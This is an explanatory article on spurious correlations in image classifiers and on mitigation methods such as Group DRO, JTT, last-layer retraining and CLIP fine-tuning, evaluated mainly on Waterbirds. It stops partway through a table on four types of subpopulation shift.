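# When Spurious-Correlation Mitigation Methods Fail Under Distribution Shift

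## Spurious correlations and the methods meant to remove them

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between the label and a property of the input that isn't part of what the label means. A classifier that relies on such a property can do well during development, then fail once the link weakens or disappears. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects several cases. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, most "butterfly" photographs also show flowers, and most "tench" photographs show a fisherman holding the fish. Networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on hospital-specific metal tokens.

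The flowers, the fisherman and the metal tokens are spurious features. They predict the label in the training data but do not belong to the class, so they may not predict it in other data. The shape of a butterfly's wings is a core feature, which belongs to the class and keeps predicting the label when circumstances change. A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. A model that relies on a spurious feature makes more mistakes when a shift breaks the link between that feature and the label.

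Researchers have not fully settled why a network would prefer the flower to the butterfly. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) set out the main hypotheses in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*. The core feature may predict the label only partly, perhaps because it is noisy. The spurious feature may be simpler, and neural networks tend to learn simple features. Or the spurious feature may work for such a large majority of examples that using it lowers the training error efficiently. Their experiments with small networks on synthetic data suggest that these causes interact. On an easy task, networks trained in the ordinary way did not use the spurious feature until about 99% of the examples carried the correlation. On a task with a complicated true boundary, larger networks relied less on the spurious feature than small ones did. But larger networks did worse when the core feature could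 not fully separate the classes, at least where few examples broke the correlation.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on the problem uses one dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built to study it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. The task is to look at the bird and classify it as a waterbird or a landbird, so the background is the spurious feature and the bird itself supplies the core features.

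A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four:

| Group | Training images | Share | Prediction from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Landbird (right) |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | Waterbird (wrong) |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | Landbird (wrong) |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Waterbird (right) |

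Some papers, including that of Kirichenko and colleagues, give the same counts but swap both the bird and background labels, listing the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water and the 56 as landbirds on water. The table's labels match those of Sagawa and colleagues, who give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images.

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, in which the correlation does not hold. A model that uses only the background classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, which is 95.0%. It misclassifies all 240 images in the minority groups, but overall accuracy alone does not reveal this.

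Ordinary training offers little incentive to do better. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the usual baseline, picks the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all n training examples, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong each prediction is. Sorting the examples by group turns that average into a weighted sum:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

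Here n_g is the number of examples in group g and L_g is the average loss within it. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.012, so getting all of them wrong adds 1.2 percentage points to the training error.

For this reason, researchers report both worst-group accuracy and average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model performs worst, which is zero for the background-only model. Average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. This weighting matters on Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class in the validation and test sets to have enough minority images for measurement. The background-only model would therefore get half of the test images wrong, but its weighted average accuracy would still be 95%.

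Real networks fall between the two extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had been pretrained on ImageNet, and it reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% in the worst group. On the training images, it was 100% accurate in every group. It had memorized the minority examples without learning a rule that carried over to new ones, so training accuracy, even broken down by group, could not have exposed the problem.

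A method's reported gain over ERM also depends heavily on how thoroughly the ERM baseline was tuned. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 settings for each method, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and got 85.5% from plain ERM.

Worst-group accuracy suits one kind of distribution shift, a change in group proportions. Sagawa and colleagues treat the training data as a mixture of groups and aim for good performance on any other mixture of the same groups. For example, waterbirds on land might go from 1% of the images to 50% but still look the same. Accuracy on any such mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst of them. This guarantee no longer holds if the images within a group change, as with a new camera or a desert background,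 or if the rule that assigns labels changes. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates the problem from domain generalization, in which a model trained on photographs must classify, say, cartoons. In an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, a correction for background reliance clearly helped on images with swapped backgrounds but only slightly on ImageNet-R, which differs from ordinary photographs mainly in other ways.

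### Group balancing and Group DRO

When every training example has a group label, the simplest remedy is to balance the groups. Idrissi and colleagues compared two methods. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, 56 from each of four groups. Reweighting keeps every image but draws from each group equally often, so each waterbird on land is drawn about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. With either method, the background no longer predicts the label in the data used for training. Subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds, and reweighting reached 87.6%. Subsampling probably works with so few images partly because the network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet.

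Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) changes the objective instead of the sampling. It minimizes the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then updates the network with a step proportional to the group's weight. This concentrates training on whichever group currently has a high loss, regardless of its size.

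Unlike Group DRO, balancing does not adjust the weight of each group according to its loss. Some groups are harder to fit than others, so drawing them equally often can leave their losses unequal. In the MultiNLI dataset, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are spuriously linked to contradiction. Drawing the groups equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ERM, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

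Group DRO can fail to improve on ERM when a network is large enough to fit every training example perfectly. The loss is then near zero in every group, so the maximum is also near zero, leaving almost nothing to minimize. Sagawa and colleagues found this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognize blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. With standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The researchers fixed this by keeping the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by ending training early or by strongly penalizing large parameter values. On Waterbirds, a penalty 10,000 times the usual one brought Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. ERM fell to 21.3% under the same penalty, because a network that can no longer fit every example loses accuracy on the rare groups first. Adding a term proportional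 to 1/√n_g to each group's loss, on the grounds that small groups overfit more, raised Group DRO to 90.5%.

Both approaches need a group label for every training example, so someone must have already identified and annotated the spurious feature. They also need minority examples that represent their group well, because giving 56 photographs a higher weight or sampling rate adds no new information.

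### Group inference

Annotating groups is expensive, and several methods try to guess them. The best-known is Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. It rests on the observation that a network with limited training time tends to fit the examples that follow the spurious correlation and to miss those that do not. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a model by ERM for a limited number of epochs T, an epoch being one pass through the training data.
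2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong. They form the error set.
3. Copy each example in the error set λ times into a new training set, and every other example once.
4. Train a second model by ERM on the new set, and use that one.

On Waterbirds the best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100. If the first training step goes on too long, the model memorizes the data and the error set may be empty. If it stops too soon, the errors carry little information about the groups.

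Liu and colleagues compared the error set with the true groups. It contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but these made up only 19.1% of the set. The rates the paper reports for the other groups imply that more than half of the set was waterbirds on water, whose background correctly predicts their label. This is probably because waterbirds are only 23% of the training images, so the first model underpredicts the whole class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each example in the error set with a random one from the same group left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 86%. JTT therefore works more by changing the overall mix of groups than by finding particular difficult images, and it also corrects an imbalance between classes.

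The size of the benefit is less certain. Liu and colleagues report that JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.7%, from 72.6% with ERM. Idrissi and colleagues tuned more thoroughly and found almost no difference, with 85.5% for ERM and 85.6% for JTT. In their comparison, JTT clearly outperformed ERM only on CivilComments (67.8% against 61.3%), a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are spuriously linked to toxicity.

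Other methods vary the two stages. EIIL (Environment Inference for Invariant Learning) uses the errors of an ERM model to infer group labels and then, as Liu and colleagues describe it, learns a model that is invariant to them. SPARE builds on the finding that networks learn spurious features faster than core ones. Joshi and colleagues class it with the methods that infer groups from an ERM reference model and then retrain. All of these methods depend on the first stage. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that JTT can fail if its first model overfits, and that incorrectly inferred groups may prevent EIIL's second stage from working.

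Group inference requires ordinary training labels and, in practice, a validation set with group labels. It also assumes that an early model's errors fall mainly on minority examples. Examples that the model misclassifies for other reasons, such as a wrong label or a bird's unusual appearance, end up in the same error set and receive the same extra weight.

### Last-layer retraining

The methods described so far retrain the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether that is necessary. An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which weights those numbers to classify it. If the extractor already encodes the bird as well as the background, the only problem is how the final layer weights the numbers.

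They tested this by training networks on Waterbirds and showing them birds on a plain grey background. A network with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test images scored 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network that had never seen a minority example went from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The first two networks had therefore learned to recognize the birds almost as well as they could have, but the backgrounds in the ordinary images caused them to misclassify many of the birds.

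Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting, first trains a network by ERM on all the data, with no group information. It then freezes the feature extractor and replaces the final layer with a new one, fitted by logistic regression on a small set of data in which all groups are equally large. This set keeps the whole of the smallest group and samples the others down to its size. The regression uses a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for Group DRO. They also found that the balanced set should be held out from the first stage, since reusing training data gave clearly worse results.

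The method thus needs group labels only for a small set, but that set must contain minority examples, and the frozen features must hold the core feature in a form that a linear layer can use. Sometimes they don't. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the spurious feature and a car or truck in the bottom half as the core feature. They could recover the vehicle well from the features when the correlation between digit and label was 99% in training, but not when it was perfect. The core feature seems to become hard to recover mainly when it is harder to learn than the spurious one and the training data also contain no counterexamples. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, add that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fit the new classifier on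 features from all layers instead and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### Removing the spurious feature from the representation

Last-layer retraining leaves the background in the features and trains the classifier not to use it. More drastic methods remove it from the features. One adds a term to the training loss that penalizes statistical dependence between the network's internal representation and the spurious feature. Another, concept erasure, edits the representation so that a classifier, usually a linear one, can no longer predict the chosen property from it.

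Both normally need labels for the spurious feature, and both assume that it can be removed without also removing the core feature. The second assumption is hard to meet on Waterbirds, where the kind of bird and the kind of background have a correlation coefficient of 0.87 across the training set. A representation with no trace of the background could hardly distinguish the birds either. Measuring the dependence separately within each class avoids this problem, but the estimate for waterbirds then rests on the 56 that appear on land. Dependence is also an imperfect target. In one set of tests, Sreekumar and Boddeti made the true boundary progressively more complicated. Models that relied on the spurious feature always showed strong dependence between the features they had learned for the two properties, but on the simpler versions of the task, so did models that did not rely on it.

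Recent work tries to do without labels for the spurious feature by making an assumption about the geometry of the representation. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) presents Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), which computes the centre of each class from the features of a frozen ERM model. NSF treats examples that lie closer to another class's centre than to their own as the minority. It estimates where each class would sit without the spurious feature by taking the midpoint between the average majority example and the average minority example. It then rescales the features to draw all examples of the class towards that point and trains a new classifier.

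The assumption is that the spurious feature is strong. In the simplified two-class model that Li and colleagues analyse, let ρ be the share of each class that follows the correlation and B the size of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. A minority example lies closer to the wrong centre only if

$$(2\rho-1)\,B^{2}>1$$

B must exceed only 1.05 when ρ = 0.95 but 2.2 when ρ = 0.6, so a moderate correlation could bias a model and still go undetected. The paper lists weaker biases as a limitation.

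CHORD is a successor from the same group. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a bias that is hard to see in one network's features may stand out in another's. CHORD therefore uses each of several pretrained networks to produce a candidate split of every class into majority and minority. It tests each split in the features of the model being repaired, by suppressing the difference between the two parts and checking which misplaced examples return to their own class. It then gives those examples extra weight when retraining the final layer. Like last-layer retraining, CHORD assumes that the core features are recoverable from the frozen ERM model.

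The reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.1% for NSF and 93.1% for CHORD, against 72.6% for ERM. Neither method uses group labels, but both fit their corrections on the validation split, where half the waterbirds appear on land and half the landbirds on water. These scores are therefore little evidence of how the methods would perform when the only held-out data is a random sample of the skewed training set.

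### Inputs and assumptions

Most of the older methods also need a validation set with group labels, which is easy to overlook because the labels are used for tuning, not training. The learning rate, stopping point and penalty strength that give the best average accuracy are often wrong for the worst group. Liu and colleagues found that JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% when they tuned it for average accuracy. The validation set can be small. A tenth of the original, 119 images, still gave 86.9%, though a twentieth gave 76.0%. Idrissi and colleagues observed the same dependence in all seven methods they compared, with losses of 10 to 24 points averaged over four datasets. Even plain ERM needed group labels for validation to reach its best result.

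| Method | What it must be given | What must be true of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | Group labels for all training examples | The few minority examples represent their group well |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training examples; strong regularization | As above; a group's high loss comes from the spurious feature and not from bad labels |
| JTT | Group labels for a validation set | An early ERM model errs mainly on minority examples |
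| EIIL, SPARE | Group labels for a validation set | An ERM model's behaviour reveals the groups |
| Last-layer retraining | A small group-balanced set, separate from the training data | A linear layer can read the core feature from the ERM model's features |
| Decorrelation losses, concept erasure | Labels for the spurious feature | Removing the spurious feature leaves the core feature intact |
| NSF (2025) | Held-out data with class labels | The spurious feature is strong enough to pull minority examples towards the wrong class |
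| CHORD (2026) | Held-out data with class labels; several pretrained networks | The core feature is recoverable from the ERM model's features |

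## Checking that a spurious correlation explains the errors

All the methods described so far assume that a classifier fails because it relies on a spurious feature. But a class can also have low accuracy because its labels are wrong, its members look very different from one another, or the training set contains too few examples of it. Removing a spurious feature fixes none of these problems, so the first step is to find out how many of the errors the feature could explain.

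### The accuracy discrepancy

The accuracy discrepancy is a model's accuracy on images that contain some attribute, minus its accuracy on images that do not. For a dataset D and an attribute s, which is 1 when present and 0 when absent:

$$\delta(D,s)=\mathrm{acc}(D\mid s=1)-\mathrm{acc}(D\mid s=0)$$

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) used this measure to study CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts images and texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers in a shared space. It can classify a picture without further training by finding the phrase with the closest embedding, such as "a photo of a waterbird". With a ResNet-50 image network, CLIP recognized 91.6% of waterbirds on water but only 59.0% of those on land, a difference of 32.6 percentage points.

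The discrepancy alone does not show what share of the errors the attribute explains. If q is the share of a class's images that lack the attribute, the error rate for the class splits into two parts:

$$1-\mathrm{acc}(D)=\big[1-\mathrm{acc}(D\mid s=1)\big]+q\,\delta(D,s)$$

The missing attribute could account for the second part, provided the two sets of images are otherwise equally hard. Half the waterbirds in the test set appear on land, so the ResNet-50 version has an error rate of 8.4 + 16.3 = 24.7%. The background could explain about two thirds of that. A larger, vision-transformer version of CLIP recognized only 55.6% of waterbirds on water and 34.0% on land. Its error rate is 44.4 + 10.8 = 55.2%, so the background could explain only about a fifth. The rest may come from the unusual category name. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss, which doesn't correct for backgrounds, raised this model's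 worst-group accuracy from 34.0% to 89.7%.

Natural photographs often don't meet the condition of equal difficulty. A can opener photographed without a can may also have an unusual design or appear from an odd angle, and the discrepancy includes the effects of those differences too.

On Waterbirds the candidate attribute is known in advance. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues searched for candidates with OWL-ViT, an object detector that can look for anything named in words. They took the names from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated images, and removed any that were themselves classes in the data. They then calculated the discrepancy for each class and attribute, kept the five largest for each class, and inspected the top of the combined ranking. Five of the correlations they found in the ResNet-50 version were:

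| Attribute | Class | Discrepancy (points) | Class it is confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | Baby pacifier | 62.1 | Water bottle |
| Can | Can opener | 45.2 | Letter opener |
| Hand | Eraser | 18.5 | Pencil case |
| Ring | Whistle | 15.2 | Padlock |
| Pencil | Pencil sharpener | 8.4 | Pencil case |

This search can miss attributes that are not objects, such as lighting and contrast. It can also produce large discrepancies by chance when nearly all images of a class contain the attribute. If only two of 50 images lack it, one mistake moves the discrepancy by 50 points. Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RaVL*, therefore multiply each discrepancy by a weight, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of images with and without the attribute:

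$$w=\frac{2\min(n_1,n_0)}{n_1+n_0}$$

An even split has a weight of 1, and a split of 48 to 2 has a weight of 0.08. To test detection methods, Varma and colleagues planted correlations in CLIP models and measured what share of each method's ten top-ranked image regions contained the planted feature. Across 654 settings, the share averaged 20.0% for Yang and colleagues' approach and 21.2% for a random ranking. Yang and colleagues' approach did better when the model had learned the correlation strongly, at 42.0% against 12.5%. In 171 settings with real photographs, adding the weight to a plain ranking by discrepancy raised the share from 21.2% to 40.9%. The comparison may understate how well Yang and colleagues' approach works, because Varma and colleagues gave it clusters of image regions instead of named objects.

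A more recent tool, *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025), avoids lopsided groups by comparing the 50 or 100 images that score highest for an attribute with the same number that score lowest. GPT-4 proposes the attributes, and a newer detector scores every image for each one. Human annotators agreed with the detector about 90% of the time. Averaged over 100 ImageNet classes, Qwen3.5-9B, a multimodal language model from 2026, recognized the object in 97.0% of images with the attribute and 83.3% of images without it. This gap is probably somewhat too large, because the tool reports the largest of up to 32 noisy estimates for each class.

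### Deciding whether an attribute is spurious

A classifier may miss taxis that are not yellow, which gives "yellow" a large discrepancy. Yang and colleagues use this example to show that a large discrepancy does not prove a correlation is spurious. In many places, yellow is part of what people mean by a taxi, and a model trained to ignore the colour would lose useful evidence. Someone who knows the task has to decide whether the attribute belongs to the class, and the answer may depend on where the model will be used.

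*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, a 2020 forerunner of this approach, found that when a ResNet-50 predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, its error rate was 10.9 percentage points higher if the image showed no dog collar. This correlation is easy to call spurious, since a collar is clearly not part of a breed. The can is harder to judge, because it is not part of a can opener but usually appears when someone is using one.

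Hosseini and colleagues automate some of this judgement by asking GPT-4 whether the attribute is part of the object, whether nearly all such objects have it, and whether people could mistake one for the other. These questions rule out "screen" as a spurious attribute of laptops, for example. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) notes that human review is expensive and subjective, and that reviewers can flag attributes that are present only by chance.

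Images that contain the attribute but not the object provide stronger evidence that a model relies on the attribute, because no unusual object is present to explain the mistake. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that a harmful spurious feature alone can make an ImageNet classifier predict the class. Hosseini and colleagues ran a similar check on ImageNet photographs without the target object. Qwen3.5 wrongly reported the object in 18.8% of photographs with the attribute and 1.9% of those without it.

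### Fine-tuning CLIP to remove the correlation

After someone judges an attribute spurious, Yang and colleagues fine-tune CLIP to correct for it. CLIP's own loss makes each image's embedding more similar to that of its caption and less similar to those of other captions in the same batch. For labelled images, they generate the captions from 80 templates. They freeze the image and text networks and train only the final projections into the shared space.

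To this loss they add terms that share one formula. Let P be the set of examples that should move closer to example i, and Q the set that should move away. For each member p of P, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\langle a_i,a_p\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in P\cup Q}\exp(\langle a_i,a_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

where a is an embedding, the angle brackets measure similarity, and τ is a scaling parameter. The loss falls as example i becomes more similar to p relative to the others. The four terms differ in what they compare:

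| Added loss | Embeddings compared | Pulled together | Pushed apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive image | Images | Same class | Different classes |
| Contrastive language | Captions | Same class | Different classes |
| Spurious image | Images | Same group, such as waterbirds on land | Different groups |
| Spurious language | Captions | Same group | Different groups |

In practice, the method combines both contrastive losses with one of the two spurious losses. The image version of the spurious loss needs an attribute label for each training image, while the language version uses captions and can work without those labels.

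The spurious losses push waterbirds on land away from waterbirds on water rather than erasing the background, so another term has to keep the class close together. When Yang and colleagues dropped the contrastive image loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 77.5% to 72.0% for the image version and to 75.1% for the language version.

They compared the method with ERM, Group DRO and ordinary fine-tuning in three experiments on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. All figures are percentages:

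| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Baby pacifier, worst group | Can opener, average | Can opener, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 90.8 | 44.9 | 30.8 | 86.4 | 75.0 |
| Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss | 81.3 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 76.8 | 68.0 |
| ERM | 93.5 | 54.4 | 96.2 | 80.1 | 68.0 |
| Group DRO | 83.3 | 73.7 | 93.1 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| New method, language version | 84.7 | 77.5 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 68.0 |
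| New method, image version | 83.2 | 77.5 | not reported | 75.7 | 72.0 |

On Waterbirds, the new method's worst-group accuracy of 77.5% is well above ERM's 54.4% and somewhat above Group DRO's 73.7%. But fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss reached 77.1% without any information about backgrounds, so the added terms contributed little to accuracy. The gain over ERM also came with a drop of 9 to 10 points in average accuracy. With the vision transformer there was no such drop, but Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was about the same as that of the new method's image version (90.8% and 90.5%).

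Varma and colleagues later tested Yang and colleagues' method on 192 of their settings with real photographs. Worst-group accuracy averaged 33.6% with that method, compared with 31.4% with standard fine-tuning and 39.1% with Varma and colleagues' own method.

In the baby pacifier experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on only two classes, pacifiers and water bottles. Before fine-tuning, CLIP recognized all the pacifiers pictured with a baby but only 30.8% of those without one. ERM raised worst-group accuracy to 96.2%, the same as the new method. These percentages fit a group of 26 images, with 8 correct before fine-tuning and 25 after. The improvement is too large to be chance, but it did not require a method designed for spurious correlations. The worst-group accuracy is higher than the average accuracy of 94.9%, so it apparently covers only the pacifier images.

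### The can opener case

In the same experiment on can openers and letter openers, worst-group accuracy fell from 75.0% before fine-tuning to 68.0% with both ERM and the language version of the new method, and to 72.0% with the image version. Only Group DRO raised it, to 76.0%. Every method lowered average accuracy, by 6 to 13 points.

Yang and colleagues offer four explanations:

- **Varied class.** Can openers come in many designs. A can in the picture may hide the problem, because CLIP recognized some unusual openers when a can was visible.
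- **Little data.** The training set may contain too few examples of a particular design for the model to learn it.
- **Label noise.** Some labels may be wrong or debatable, which is more likely in a varied class.
- **Similar metal parts.** The metal of an opener looks like the metal of a can, which makes it hard to suppress one without the other.

All four causes are plausible, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they act together. But the study did not separate their effects by adding images of rare designs, fixing wrong labels, or measuring accuracy by type of opener. The only evidence for variation and similar metal is example pictures, and for label noise the paper only cites earlier work.

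The differences between the scores may also be too small to need explaining. The test set has 50 images per class, and splitting a class by whether a can is present makes the groups smaller. Scores of 68.0%, 72.0% and 76.0% are consistent with 17, 18 and 19 correct in a group of 25 images. In a group that size, each image would be worth 4 percentage points, and the best fine-tuned model would have classified only two more images correctly than the worst. The starting score of 75.0% is not possible with 25 images, so it probably comes from a different group.

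A confidence interval shows how little such a group can establish. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed accuracy, n is the number of images and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For ERM's 17 correct out of 25, the interval runs from 48% to 83%. For Group DRO's 19 out of 25, it runs from 57% to 89%. Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison somewhat sharper, but not by enough. Even if Group DRO got all of ERM's 17 images right plus two more, two differences would both favour the same model half the time by chance.

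The result is evidence against a recovery like the one on pacifiers, where accuracy rose above 90%, but it cannot show whether any method slightly raised or lowered accuracy on the worst group. The fall in average accuracy is better supported because it is based on about 100 images.

Wrong labels in the test set add uncertainty. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. At that rate, three of the 25 images would be mislabelled, which could move a score by 12 points, though the rate for can openers may differ.

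Model selection is another weak point. Yang and colleagues stopped training where worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this kind of selection becomes unreliable when the validation set has few minority examples. The paper lists 50 images per class for both the validation set and the test set. If these are the same images, the reported scores are also too favourable.

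Finally, Yang and colleagues measured the 45.2-point discrepancy in a different setting, on training images and apparently with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. The later test allowed only two answers, and CLIP's worst-group accuracy was already 75.0%, so the gap to any other group was at most 25 points. Many of the original errors may have been confusions with classes that the later test excluded. The pacifier gap, by contrast, was still 69.2 points on the validation images, which left much more for fine-tuning to correct.

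### Attention maps and the AIoU score

Because accuracy on so few images is uncertain, Yang and colleagues also examined which parts of the images the model seemed to rely on. They used Grad-CAM, which weights the network's internal feature maps by how strongly the score of a chosen class responds to each one, producing a heatmap of the regions that raise that score. For can openers, the original CLIP's heatmap often highlighted the can.

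To turn heatmaps into a number, they introduced the adjusted intersection-over-union (AIoU). It starts from the overlap between a heatmap M and a box B drawn around the object, summed over all pixels u:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(M,B)=\frac{\sum_{u}\min(M_u,B_u)}{\sum_{u}\max(M_u,B_u)}$$

It then compares the heatmap for the correct class y with whichever other class's heatmap overlaps the box most:

$$\mathrm{AIoU}=\frac{\mathrm{IoU}(M_y,B_y)}{\mathrm{IoU}(M_y,B_y)+\max_{y'\neq y}\mathrm{IoU}(M_{y'},B_y)}$$

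An AIoU score of 0.5 means that the two heatmaps cover the object equally well. In the pacifier experiment, ERM and the new method had the same accuracy, but worst-group AIoU was 0.454 for ERM and 0.645 for the new method. A low score could be a useful warning, because a model with only two possible answers can be accurate by recognizing water bottles and calling everything else a pacifier.

Other results from the same study make the score hard to interpret. Before fine-tuning, CLIP classified 93.4% of landbirds correctly on land and 44.9% on water, but its AIoU was nearly the same in both groups (0.471 and 0.479). After ERM, AIoU was below 0.19 for landbirds and about 0.92 for waterbirds on either background, so the score varied with the class rather than the spurious feature. In the can opener experiment, Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy of the fine-tuned models but the lowest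 worst-group AIoU, 0.205.

A heatmap that overlaps more with the object does not establish that the classifier relies more on the object. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain tumour classifier to produce more consistent Grad-CAM maps. The share of the heatmap that fell inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. They then changed the highlighted pixels to see how much the prediction depended on them. One measure of this dependence improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

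Heatmaps can also highlight the location of a feature that is absent from the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model trained to rely on a marker at a fixed place in the image. In 92% of images without the marker, the Grad-CAM map still peaked at that place. This reveals the model's learned reliance on the marker, but it does not identify what determined the prediction for a particular image.

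In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also found false alarms. They tested four related heatmap methods, though not Grad-CAM, on models that they knew either used or ignored a planted signal, such as a hospital tag. The heatmaps tended to highlight the signal even when the model ignored it. In a 200-person study, participants who had not been told about possible spurious signals did not reliably reject models that relied on them, whichever type of explanation they saw.

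To establish which models relied on the signal, Adebayo and colleagues took images without the signal that a model did not assign to the linked class, added the signal, and recorded how often the prediction switched to that class. They treated a model as reliant if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and as unaffected if it switched less than 10% of the time. Yang and colleagues report no equivalent test for can openers, which would be to add a can to pictures of letter openers and count how many CLIP then classifies as can openers.

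## Defining the groups and the expected shift

If a test of this kind shows that a classifier relies on some attribute, the user still has to decide which groups matter and how their shares might change, because a method protects only against changes among groups that the user supplies or the method can infer. Group DRO, for example, is designed to handle any new mixture of the listed groups, but not unlisted groups.

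A poor choice of groups can hide a failure completely. With one group per class, a Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background has a training accuracy of 3,498/3,682 = 95.0% on landbirds and 1,057/1,113 = 95.0% on waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy therefore looks excellent, and there is no basis for Group DRO to favour either group. Splitting each class by background lowers the worst-group accuracy to zero.

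### Four types of subpopulation shift

A subpopulation shift is a change in the shares of groups between training and use, and a spurious correlation that disappears is only one kind. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, distinguished four. They describe an input x by its core features x_core and its attributes a, such as the background, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label y into three factors:

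$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to stay the same. The second is what the attribute adds to that evidence, and the third is how common the class is.

For example, suppose a photograph shows water and a bird so blurred that it is equally likely to be a landbird or a waterbird. If 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear on water, the second factor for "waterbird" is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, which raises the probability from 50% to 95%. Where backgrounds are unrelated to birds, the factor is 1 and the probability should stay at 50%. If the bird is clear enough to identify, the factor is 1 whether or not backgrounds are related to birds. An ideal classifier would therefore use the background only when the bird is unclear,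 but real networks also use it when the bird is clearly visible.

The four types differ in which factor changes and how:

| Type of shift | Training data | New data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
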